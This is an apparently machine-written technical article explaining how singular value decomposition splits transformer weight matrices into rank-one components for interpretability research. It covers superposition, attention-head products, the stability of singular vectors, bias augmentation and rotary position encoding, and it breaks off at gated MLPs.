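# Singular value decomposition of neural network weight matrices: separating rank-one components for analysis

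## Weight matrices, features and the search for parts of a network

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a linear algebra method that writes any matrix as a sum of very simple matrices. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to the networks' weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. These matrices hold nearly everything a network has learned. A mid-sized language model has hundreds of them, and the largest have tens of millions of entries, too many to interpret one by one. SVD splits each matrix into pieces that a person can study, label and remove individually. It is harder to determine whether those pieces match the units of the network's own computation.

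### Directions in, directions out

A weight matrix W takes a vector x, a list of numbers, and returns another vector, y = Wx. Each entry of y is the dot product of x and one row of W, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For vectors of given lengths, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles), and negative when the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees.

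The simplest kind of matrix responds to only one input direction. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, −0.6), and let the matrix compute the dot product of the input x with v, then multiply u by the result. The input (5, 0) has a dot product of 3 with v, so the output is 3u, or (2.4, −1.8). The input (4, −3) is orthogonal to v, so the output is zero. Researchers say that such a matrix reads v and writes u, and they call it a rank-one matrix. The rule is hard to guess from the matrix's entries, which are 0.48, 0.64, −0.36 and −0.48. A matrix in a real network responds to many directions and maps each to a different output, and its entries combine all of these mappings.

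### One layer of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. One example is GPT-2-medium, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used in some of the early SVD work. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that it has 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer, vectors of 1,024 numbers, 4,096 neurons per layer, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 353 million parameters.

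The model first turns each token into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory. Because layers only add to the stream, its final value is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to the linearity of this arrangement, in which each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and returns its output through another. Multiplying an early layer's output matrix by a late layer's input matrix shows how much the late layer reads of what the early layer wrote, however many layers lie between them.

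Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It computes a query W_Q xᵢ for the current token i and a key W_K xⱼ for every token j up to that point. Each query and key is a vector of 64 numbers (1,024 divided among 16 heads). The attention score is the dot product of the query and key, divided by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then computes a value W_V xⱼ for each token, averages the values with those weights, and uses W_O to turn the average back into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which it adds to the stream at token i.

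The four matrices matter only in pairs. Before division, the score is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, so the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK matrix, determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V, the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from there and in what form. Rotating the 64 inner coordinates in W_V and undoing the rotation in W_O leaves the OV matrix and all the model's outputs unchanged, so a single row of W_V has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat the two products as separable operations, with the qualification that, because of softmax, a high score for one token lowers the share of all the others.

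Both products are 1,024 by 1,024, but their rank is at most 64 because everything that passes through them has to fit into 64 numbers. Each product therefore maps at least 960 of 1,024 suitably chosen orthogonal input directions to zero.

After attention comes the MLP, two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. W_in turns the stream into 4,096 numbers, the function acts on each number separately, and W_out turns the results back into 1,024. The 4,096 numbers in the middle are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole block as a sum over neurons. With column vectors it is

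MLP(x) = Σₘ g(rₘ · x) wₘ,

where rₘ is a row of W_in, wₘ is a column of W_out and g is the nonlinear function. Each neuron thus reads one direction and writes one direction, much like the rank-one matrix above, but with a bend in the middle.

The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, one can calculate how much each head and MLP contributed to a given token's logit.

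| Matrix in GPT-2-medium | Rows × columns | Greatest possible rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (one head) | 64 × 1,024 | 64 |
| W_O (one head) | 1,024 × 64 | 64 |
| QK and OV products (one head) | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 |
| W_in | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 |
| W_out | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 |
| W_U | 50,257 × 1,024 | 1,024 |

This account leaves out biases, which are constant terms, and layer normalisation, which centres the vector before each block and divides it by its standard deviation. Ferrando and colleagues note that treating the standard deviation as constant makes normalisation a linear map plus a constant, which can be merged into the next matrix. This is an approximation, because the standard deviation changes from token to token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the simplified picture, arguing that it highlights the structural fact that matters most here, that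 many components add to a common stream.

### Why not study neurons?

Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. This makes them less natural as parts to study than they first appear. Each of GPT-2-medium's 98,304 neurons gives one number per token, so a researcher can collect the texts on which that number is high, but those texts often have nothing to do with one another. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. A stronger explainer might do better today, but the post adds that serious attempts on image and text models of realistic size have all found polysemantic neurons.

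Work from 2026 has weakened the case against neurons somewhat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This circuit is as small as the best one found with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

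In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) went on to search the same model for groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts. One group has six neurons spread over six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are active almost everywhere, out of 86,016 in those layers, left most predictions after "an" nearly unchanged.

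However, a small circuit can perform a function that is not legible in any single neuron. Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, so the function belongs to the group. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and for twelve or more layers' contributions on 3.3%. Much of the computation may still have no short description in terms of neurons.

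Another problem is that neurons exist only in the middle of the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so distinguishes those coordinates from other directions. No such function acts on the residual stream. Setting layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore no better a unit than any other direction, and studying attention heads or the stream requires another way to find meaningful directions.

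### Features as directions, and superposition

Researchers usually assume that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the general claim that an internal vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. The features may be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from feature strengths to vector has to be linear. If the directions are orthogonal and of length one, the dot product of the internal vector with a feature's direction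 equals that feature's strength.

A space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly represents many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal, which is called superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network could store all five, spread around the plane like the corners of a pentagon.

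The overlap causes errors when a dot product is used to measure a feature's strength. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the dot product of two unit vectors at that angle is about 0.31, so the measurement for one feature also includes about 31% of each neighbour's strength. Applying a nonlinear function after the dot product can remove small errors like these if few features are active at once.

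Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which two features that are either on or off share a single dimension, stored as the first minus the second. A positive number means that the first is on, and a negative number means that the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens less often as the features become rarer. However, a purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance of either feature, no matter how rare they are.

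Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. If two features each lie along a separate neuron and both directions are then rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal. SVD always returns orthogonal directions for a matrix, so it suits this case far better than superposition, where feature directions overlap.

### A task for testing explanations

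In work on attention heads, researchers often use the indirect object identification (IOI) task to test ways of dividing up a network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual measure is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

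Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. If an experimenter disables the name movers, backup heads take over the copying, which complicates any test that relies on disabling heads.

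*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so the score evidently depends on the prompts and the marking. IOI has lasted as a task for the same reasons the paper gives for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with an existing account of the mechanism.

### Reading weights and reading activations

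That account came largely from running the model on prompts and observing or altering its activations, the vectors it computes as it runs. Sparse autoencoders also start from activations, collected over a large body of text. These methods can find only what the chosen text activates, and an autoencoder must also be trained and introduces its own error. Weights are the same for every prompt. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes weights as channels that determine which parts of a model can pass information to which others, and activations as the traffic through those channels on particular inputs.

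Wang used the weights alone, without any text, to score every pair of components by how closely the directions one writes align with those the other reads. The highest-scoring pairs of heads included the known induction circuits, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang also grouped the heads by their scores. Running the model with one of these groups removed reduced its copying from context by 94.7%.

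Weights do not show which inputs occur, so a matrix may strongly amplify a direction that no real text produces. Elhage and colleagues (2021) also warned that weights on correlated variables can mislead, as they can in ordinary regression. For example, a head may have a weight of zero for some job merely because another head already does it.

SVD works directly on a network's weights and needs no text, labels or training. Given a weight matrix, it returns a list of input directions, each paired with an output direction and ranked by how strongly the matrix acts on it. But a direction the matrix acts on strongly may not carry a feature. This raises the question of whether the directions a network uses can be read from its weights without running it.

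## How the decomposition splits a matrix into separate parts

SVD writes a matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is a component. The read vector vᵢ and the write vector uᵢ both have length one, and the singular value σᵢ is a positive number. The product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th entry of uᵢ times the k-th entry of vᵢ. The read vectors are orthogonal to one another, and so are the write vectors. Components come in descending order of singular value, and their number, r, is the rank of W. Textbooks usually write the same decomposition as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the write vectors, the columns of V are the read vectors and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal.

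Given an input x, a component computes the dot product vᵢᵀx, multiplies it by σᵢ and writes that much of uᵢ. The output of W is the sum of what its components write:

Wx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀx)uᵣ.

Every matrix has such a decomposition. Higham (2015), in *The Singular Value Decomposition*, credits Beltrami with the decomposition in 1873 and Golub and Kahan with the first reliable way to compute it in 1965. The first component comes from the input of length one that W stretches most. That input is v₁, the length of its output is σ₁, and the direction of its output is u₁. Each later component is found the same way among inputs orthogonal to all the earlier v vectors, until W sends every remaining input to zero.

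This makes the read vectors orthogonal by construction. The write vectors are also orthogonal. If the output for v₂ lay partly along the output for v₁, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would give a longer output, so v₁ would not be the input that W stretches most. W turns the sphere of all inputs of length one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes.

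Names and letters vary between papers. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, call v the trigger, u the write and σ the strength. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, call the components of MLP matrices "Detector-Effector Units". *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, writes inputs as row vectors to the left of the matrix. This swaps the roles of the letters, so u is the input direction and v is the output direction.

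### A matrix small enough to do by hand

Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The read vectors of any matrix W are eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are vectors that WᵀW only rescales. The scaling factors are the squares of the singular values. Here WᵀW has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It multiplies (1, 1) by 45 and (1, −1) by 5, so σ₁ = √45, about 6.71, and σ₂ = √5, about 2.24. Dividing these vectors by their length, √2, gives the read vectors. W sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1), and scaling those outputs to length one gives the write vectors.

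| | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular value | √45 ≈ 6.71 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Read vector | (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71) | (1, −1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, −0.71) |
| Write vector | (1, 3)/√10 ≈ (0.32, 0.95) | (3, −1)/√10 ≈ (0.95, −0.32) |
| Rows of the component | (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) | (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

Adding the two components entry by entry gives back (3, 0) and (4, 5). The squares of W's entries add up to 50. The squares of the first component's entries add up to 45 and those of the second add up to 5, which are the squares of the singular values. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the total.

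### What "separately" means

A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and in all of them the outputs of the pieces add up to the output of the matrix. For example, W can be split into its columns. The first piece then has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and the second has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 5). The pieces read the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their output directions, (3, 4) and (0, 5), overlap. For the input (1, 1), each piece outputs a vector with a squared length of 25, but the total output, (3, 9), has a squared length of 90. The other 40 comes from the overlap and has no natural attribution to either piece.

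In SVD the write vectors are orthogonal, so the overlap terms vanish and the squared length of the output is an exact sum:

‖Wx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣᵀx)².

For x = (1, 0), the first component produces (1.5, 4.5) and the second produces (1.5, −0.5). Their squared lengths are 22.5 and 2.5, which add up to 25, the squared length of the output (3, 4). Each component's share depends on the input. For x = (1, −0.8), the output is (3, 0), which has a squared length of 9. The first component contributes only 0.9, or 10%, although it accounts for 90% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

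Orthogonality also allows one component to be removed without changing the others. Subtracting the k-th component from W leaves a matrix whose SVD consists of the remaining components, unchanged. The edited matrix maps vₖ to zero, never writes along uₖ, and treats every input orthogonal to vₖ as before. Removing a column does not eliminate output along that column's direction. If the first column of the example is deleted, the second still writes (0, 5), which lies partly along the first column's direction, (3, 4). Apart from the choice of signs and of vectors for equal singular values, SVD is the only way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces with orthogonal read vectors and orthogonal write vectors.

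All of this is true of any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, so it gives no evidence about what a network does. Manvi and Tajreen make this point about a check in their own tests on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The check requires a correlation above 0.99 between how strongly an input matches a read vector and how much of the output lies along the matching write vector. Almost every component passes by construction, so the check does not distinguish the components a model uses from those it does not. Orthogonal components can also respond to the same texts, since v₁ᵀx and v₂ᵀx may rise and fall together on real inputs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) are suitably cautious, writing that each direction "can, in principle, support a distinct subfunction".

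### The best approximation of a given rank

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to W than the sum of W's k largest components. Higham gives the theorem for two common measures of distance. The Frobenius norm measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries, which makes the error the square root of σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ². The spectral norm measures it as the most that the difference between the matrices can stretch an input of length one, which makes the error σₖ₊₁. In the example, keeping only the first component gives an error of √5 by either measure.

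This makes SVD a good tool for compression. Higham treats the pixel values of a 1,067 by 1,600 photograph of a blackboard as a matrix and keeps 40 components. The result needs 6% of the storage and preserves all the key features of the picture, with some visible degradation. The individual components would not be expected to correspond to distinct parts of the picture, such as single chalk marks.

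In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) asked whether the components of a matrix of test scores could be underlying abilities. The matrix held many people's scores on a series of tests, and psychologists hoped to explain such scores by a few abilities. Eckart and Young called this reading of the components hypothetical and proposed supporting it by giving the same tests to two groups of people, decomposing each group's scores separately, and checking whether the vectors on the test side agree. The theorem itself does not answer the question. It is also older than their paper. According to a message on Netlib (1987), an archive of mathematical software, Erhard Schmidt proved it in 1907 in the more general setting of integral operators.

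The theorem's measure of error gives every entry of the matrix equal weight, which amounts to averaging the output error over inputs spread evenly in all directions. The inputs to a layer of a trained network are not spread evenly, so the best approximation to W by this measure may be a poor approximation to what W does on text.

Manvi and Tajreen ran Gemma-2-2B on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and calculated the share of a layer's squared output that lay along each write vector, minus the share along a random direction. For the output matrix of the MLP in layer 12, the average was 0.015 for components of the whole matrix and 0.122 when they cut the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately. They conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix is a poor summary of what the matrix writes in practice.

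In the default setup, however, this comparison puts the whole-matrix SVD at a disadvantage. The blocks supply 36 write vectors, so the whole-matrix SVD must too. The shares of the output along 36 orthogonal directions can add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks may overlap and count the same output several times, so their average can exceed this limit. Even so, 36 orthogonal directions with an average share of 0.015 would together carry about 54% of the output in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

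### Where the adding stops

The outputs of W_in's components no longer add up after the MLP's nonlinear function. A simple example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest. For x = (1, 0), the components in the example output (1.5, 4.5) and (1.5, −0.5). The network adds them before it applies ReLU and gets (3, 4). Applying ReLU to each part first gives (1.5, 4.5) and (1.5, 0), which add up to (3, 4.5), because ReLU sets the −0.5 to zero before it can reduce the 4.5 to 4. The results differ only where the parts have opposite signs, which is normal when hundreds of components feed each neuron.

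A component of W_in therefore has no fixed contribution to the neurons' output, and the effect of removing it depends on which other components are present. In the example, removing the first component changes the output after ReLU by (1.5, 4), and removing the second changes it by (1.5, −0.5). These changes add up to (3, 3.5), but removing both components together changes the output by (3, 4).

For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues decompose W_in and W_out separately rather than looking for components of the whole MLP. The components of W_out act after the nonlinear function, so their outputs add up exactly in the residual stream. The same is true of an OV matrix once the attention weights are fixed. The contributions of a QK matrix's components add up in the attention score but not after the softmax. Even contributions that add up exactly in the residual stream do not pass separately through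 layer normalisation into the next block.

### Signs and ties

SVD does not determine the signs of the vectors. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the component unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. In the example, the first component could equally have input vector (−0.71, −0.71) and output vector (−0.32, −0.95). Software picks one version arbitrarily. Whichever version is used, an input along vᵢ produces an output along uᵢ, and an input along −vᵢ produces an output along −uᵢ, so labeling a component requires looking at both directions.

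If two components have the same singular value, rotating their read vectors within the plane they span, and their write vectors by the same amount within theirs, gives another valid SVD of the same matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) has two singular values of 5. Its components may read and write (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), or any other pair of orthogonal unit vectors. The matrix determines the plane these vectors span, but not their directions within it.

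Exact ties between singular values hardly ever occur in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. For example, the matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.001 and 1, and its read vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing each entry by 0.0005 can give the rows (1.0005, 0.0005) and (0.0005, 1.0005). The singular values are still exactly 1.001 and 1, but the read vectors have turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

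The Eckart–Young theorem does not rule this out. The largest component of the original matrix has 1.001 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, while the largest component of the changed matrix has 0.5005 in every entry. Yet the new component approximates the original matrix almost as well as the old one, with a Frobenius error of 1.0005 instead of 1. More generally, Drineas and Ipsen prove in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximations Do Not Need a Singular Value Gap* (2018) that the quality of an approximation is stable even where the individual vectors are not.

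### How far a vector can move

Wedin (1972), in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, proved a limit on this movement. Suppose that W changes to W + E. Compare the space spanned by the k largest components' read vectors before and after the change, and let θ be the largest angle between the two spaces. Let δ be the gap between the k-th singular value of the new matrix and the (k+1)-th of the old one. If δ is positive, then

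sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ,

where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of the change. The same bound holds for the write vectors. In the near-tie above, ‖E‖ is about 0.00071 and δ is 0.001. The bound is therefore about 0.71, which is the sine of 45 degrees, so the vectors moved as far as the theorem allows. A change of the same size to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), where the gap is about 4.47, could turn its vectors by less than a hundredth of a degree.

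The gap in Wedin's theorem depends on the singular values of both the original and the changed matrix. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version that needs only the original's singular values and the size of the change, ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁, the sine is at most √2‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖). For the near-tie, this bound is 3.4, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

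Singular values are much steadier than singular vectors. Higham notes that a perturbation E moves none of them by more than ‖E‖, whatever the gaps between them. The stability of a single vector in the middle of the list depends on the gap between its singular value and the nearest one on either side. Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the LAPACK software, adds that the vectors for a cluster of close singular values can still span a well-determined space if the cluster is far from all the other values. One can then study that space as a unit, without assigning meanings to the vectors within it.

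In a neural network, the change E can come from training as well as from rounding error. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies Wedin's theorem to a weight matrix before and after one training step. If a few more steps would rotate a singular vector by 45 degrees while barely changing the matrix, the vector's exact direction is unlikely to mean much.

In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black found that many singular vectors of GPT-2's weights correspond to recognisable groups of words. A commenter pointed to their plot of the singular values of one OV matrix, where nearly all the values seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. If the large values were really that close together, their singular vectors would be more or less arbitrary, and only the space they spanned would be meaningful.

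Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading. It used a logarithmic scale and included the singular values after the 64th, which are zero apart from rounding error because the matrix has a rank of at most 64. The sharp drop there made the earlier part of the curve look flat. When they plotted only the first 64, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the instability.

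The reply is convincing for the largest components but weaker for the smallest. Singular values that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale get closer together in absolute terms as they shrink, and Wedin's bound depends on the absolute gap. If 64 values fall at a steady rate from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap between the first two is about 0.44, and the gap between the last two is about 0.03. A change with a spectral norm of 0.03 could turn the top vectors by only about four degrees, but it could mix the last two completely. MLP matrices have up to 1,024 singular values, so the gaps between them are probably smaller still. One could test this directly by adding a little random noise to a matrix, decomposing it again and checking which vectors keep their direction.

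## Choosing which matrix to decompose

There are many ways to change a transformer's weights without changing any of its outputs, and some of them completely change the SVD of an individual weight matrix. Learning about the network itself therefore requires decomposing a matrix that these changes do not affect.

### Products within an attention head

A GPT-2 head passes 64 numbers from W_V to W_O. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A, replacing W_V with AW_V and W_O with W_OA⁻¹ leaves the head's output the same, because A⁻¹ cancels A. If A is a rotation, W_V keeps its singular values and read vectors, and only its write vectors rotate. Other choices of A can change all of these, and preserve only the space that the read vectors span.

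Suppose a head has two inner numbers and W_V has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so its singular values are about 6.71 and 2.24. Choosing A = W_V⁻¹ turns W_V into the identity matrix and W_O into W_OW_V. Both singular values of the new W_V are 1, so any two orthogonal directions can serve as read vectors. Everything that distinguished one direction from another is now in the new W_O. In a real head, a suitable A makes all 64 singular values of W_V equal.

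*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the value and output matrices, called the OV matrix. The OV matrix's read and write vectors are both directions in the residual stream, so one can compare them with what other parts of the model write and read.

The same goes for queries and keys. Replacing W_K with AW_K and W_Q with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K unchanged. Each component of this matrix adds a term to the attention score and writes nothing to the residual stream. The term is σᵢ times the dot product of uᵢ with the attending token's vector, times the dot product of vᵢ with the attended token's vector.

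Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that common compression tools rescale or rotate weights without changing the model's function, so two copies of a model may have different W_V matrices. Measurements on separate factors can therefore be misleading. Kim's experiments concern gradients. In one, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but removing the heads with the smallest gradients left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%.

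### Normalisation and the scale of coordinates

SVD depends on lengths and angles, and therefore on the units of each coordinate. Rotating the residual stream is harmless, because the singular vectors rotate with it and the singular values stay the same. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, relies on this freedom to rotate. Stretching a single coordinate does change the decomposition, and layer normalisation stretches coordinates when it multiplies each one by a learned gain.

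Suppose the gains before the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) are 1 and 2. Multiplying each column by its gain gives a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 10), and a network with this matrix and gains of 1 computes the same thing. The first read vector is (0.71, 0.71) for the original matrix and about (0.40, 0.92) for the new one. The new matrix is the one to decompose, because its input coordinates have the same units as the stream that earlier layers write to.

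Ferrando and colleagues give the general formula. With column vectors, the folded matrix and bias are

W* = W diag(γ) C and b* = Wβ + b,

where γ holds the gains, β is the normalisation's own bias and C subtracts the mean. The division by the standard deviation remains, and as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes, the model has to carry it out as it runs. On any one token it scales all components by the same number, so it does not affect their directions.

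Matrices that write to the residual stream need a smaller correction. The next normalisation subtracts the mean, which erases anything written equally to all coordinates, so one can remove that part before decomposing the matrix. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the interpretability library TransformerLens makes both changes by default. Researchers who load the same model in different ways may therefore decompose different matrices without noticing.

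### Adding the biases

SVD applies to Wx, but most of GPT-2's layers compute Wx + b. Ahmad and colleagues handle this by attaching a constant 1 to the front of the input and the bias to the front of the matrix. In column form, the augmented matrices for a head of GPT-2 small, whose stream vectors have 768 numbers, are

QK: [b_Q W_Q]ᵀ [b_K W_K], which is 769 × 769,

OV: [W_Ob_V + b_O/12, W_OW_V], which is 768 × 769.

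The output bias b_O belongs to the whole layer, so each of the 12 heads gets a twelfth of it. Ahmad and colleagues report ranks of 64 for QK and 65 for OV, and mask the corresponding components in their experiments. The QK rank stays at 64 because its biases also pass through the head's 64 inner dimensions. The output bias does not, and it generally points outside the 64-dimensional space W_O can write to, so it adds one to the OV rank.

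Augmentation brings back some of the arbitrariness that the products removed. In GPT-2, changing the key bias b_K adds the same amount to all of a token's attention scores, and softmax cancels it. The key bias therefore affects the augmented QK matrix and its components without affecting the model. Setting b_K to zero first would solve this. The size of the added constant is also a choice. Once the gains are folded in, every input vector in GPT-2 small has a length of about 27.7, the square root of 768. Attaching 27.7 instead of 1, and dividing the biases by 27.7, would describe the same network with different components.

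In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) leave the QK matrix unchanged and add a fixed vector to each token vector, chosen so that W_Q or W_K maps it to the corresponding bias. This works if W_Q and W_K both have full rank, as they do in the three models studied. It seems the cleaner solution for QK because the components then depend only on W_QᵀW_K.

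### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, but most newer models use rotary position encoding. The head groups its inner coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair of the query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. Only the difference between the two tokens' positions affects the score, which before scaling is

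xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K xⱼ,

where R(i − j) is the combined rotation. The head thus has a different QK matrix for every distance, and W_QᵀW_K is the one for distance zero. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, show that all of these matrices read from the same subspaces and have a rank no greater than the head size. Within those subspaces, however, the singular vectors and values can change with distance. If a pair has turned by 90 degrees, a query and key that matched perfectly at distance zero contribute nothing to the score.

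Rotary encoding also limits the choice of A for queries and keys. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, finds that one can still rotate or rescale each pair of dimensions, but not mix different pairs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise finds that the choice is much narrower for queries and keys, but unchanged for values and outputs. The assignment of directions to fast-rotating or slow-rotating pairs therefore affects what the network computes, and it cannot be recovered from W_QᵀW_K alone.

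How much this matters varies from head to head. Bento measures the squared Frobenius norm of the change in the QK matrix between distance zero and other distances, relative to the squared norm of W_QᵀW_K. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token, had low values. The ten strongest induction heads in each model fell within the lowest 7% to 30% of heads. The distance-zero matrix is a reasonable summary of heads like these, but it may be a poor one for heads with high values.

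*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) adds some evidence from a toy model, a small attention head with rotary encoding trained on features with observable directions. The singular vectors of the distance-zero matrix lined up with the features, including one pair of features whose effect on attention depended on distance. Training had placed the features that did not depend on position in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, where rotation over the 16-token context did little harm.

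Sanyal and colleagues tested the distance-zero matrix on Llama-2-7B by scoring its components on both singular values and activations, then dropping the low-scoring ones. In layers 8 to 11, which their method had flagged as redundant, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 5.47 to 5.58. In layers 4 to 7, which it had not flagged, perplexity rose to 8.11. They argue that a matrix unsuited to rotary encoding would have raised perplexity sharply in both cases. But their printed formula for the shortened W_Q and W_K replaces the original inner coordinates with the components themselves, so the rotation would act on the wrong pairs. Their error bound assumes the original coordinates. Until that discrepancy is resolved, the test is only weak evidence that the distance-zero matrix suits models with rotary encoding.

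Franco, Rohr and colleagues again modify the token vectors, replacing each with one that W_Q or W_K maps to the rotated query or key. A single SVD then gives the exact score at every distance, but the stream direction a component responds to now changes with the token's position. Shifting two tokens by the same number of positions, with their stream vectors unchanged, preserves their score but generally changes how much each component contributes to it.

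### Gated MLPs

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down (g(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

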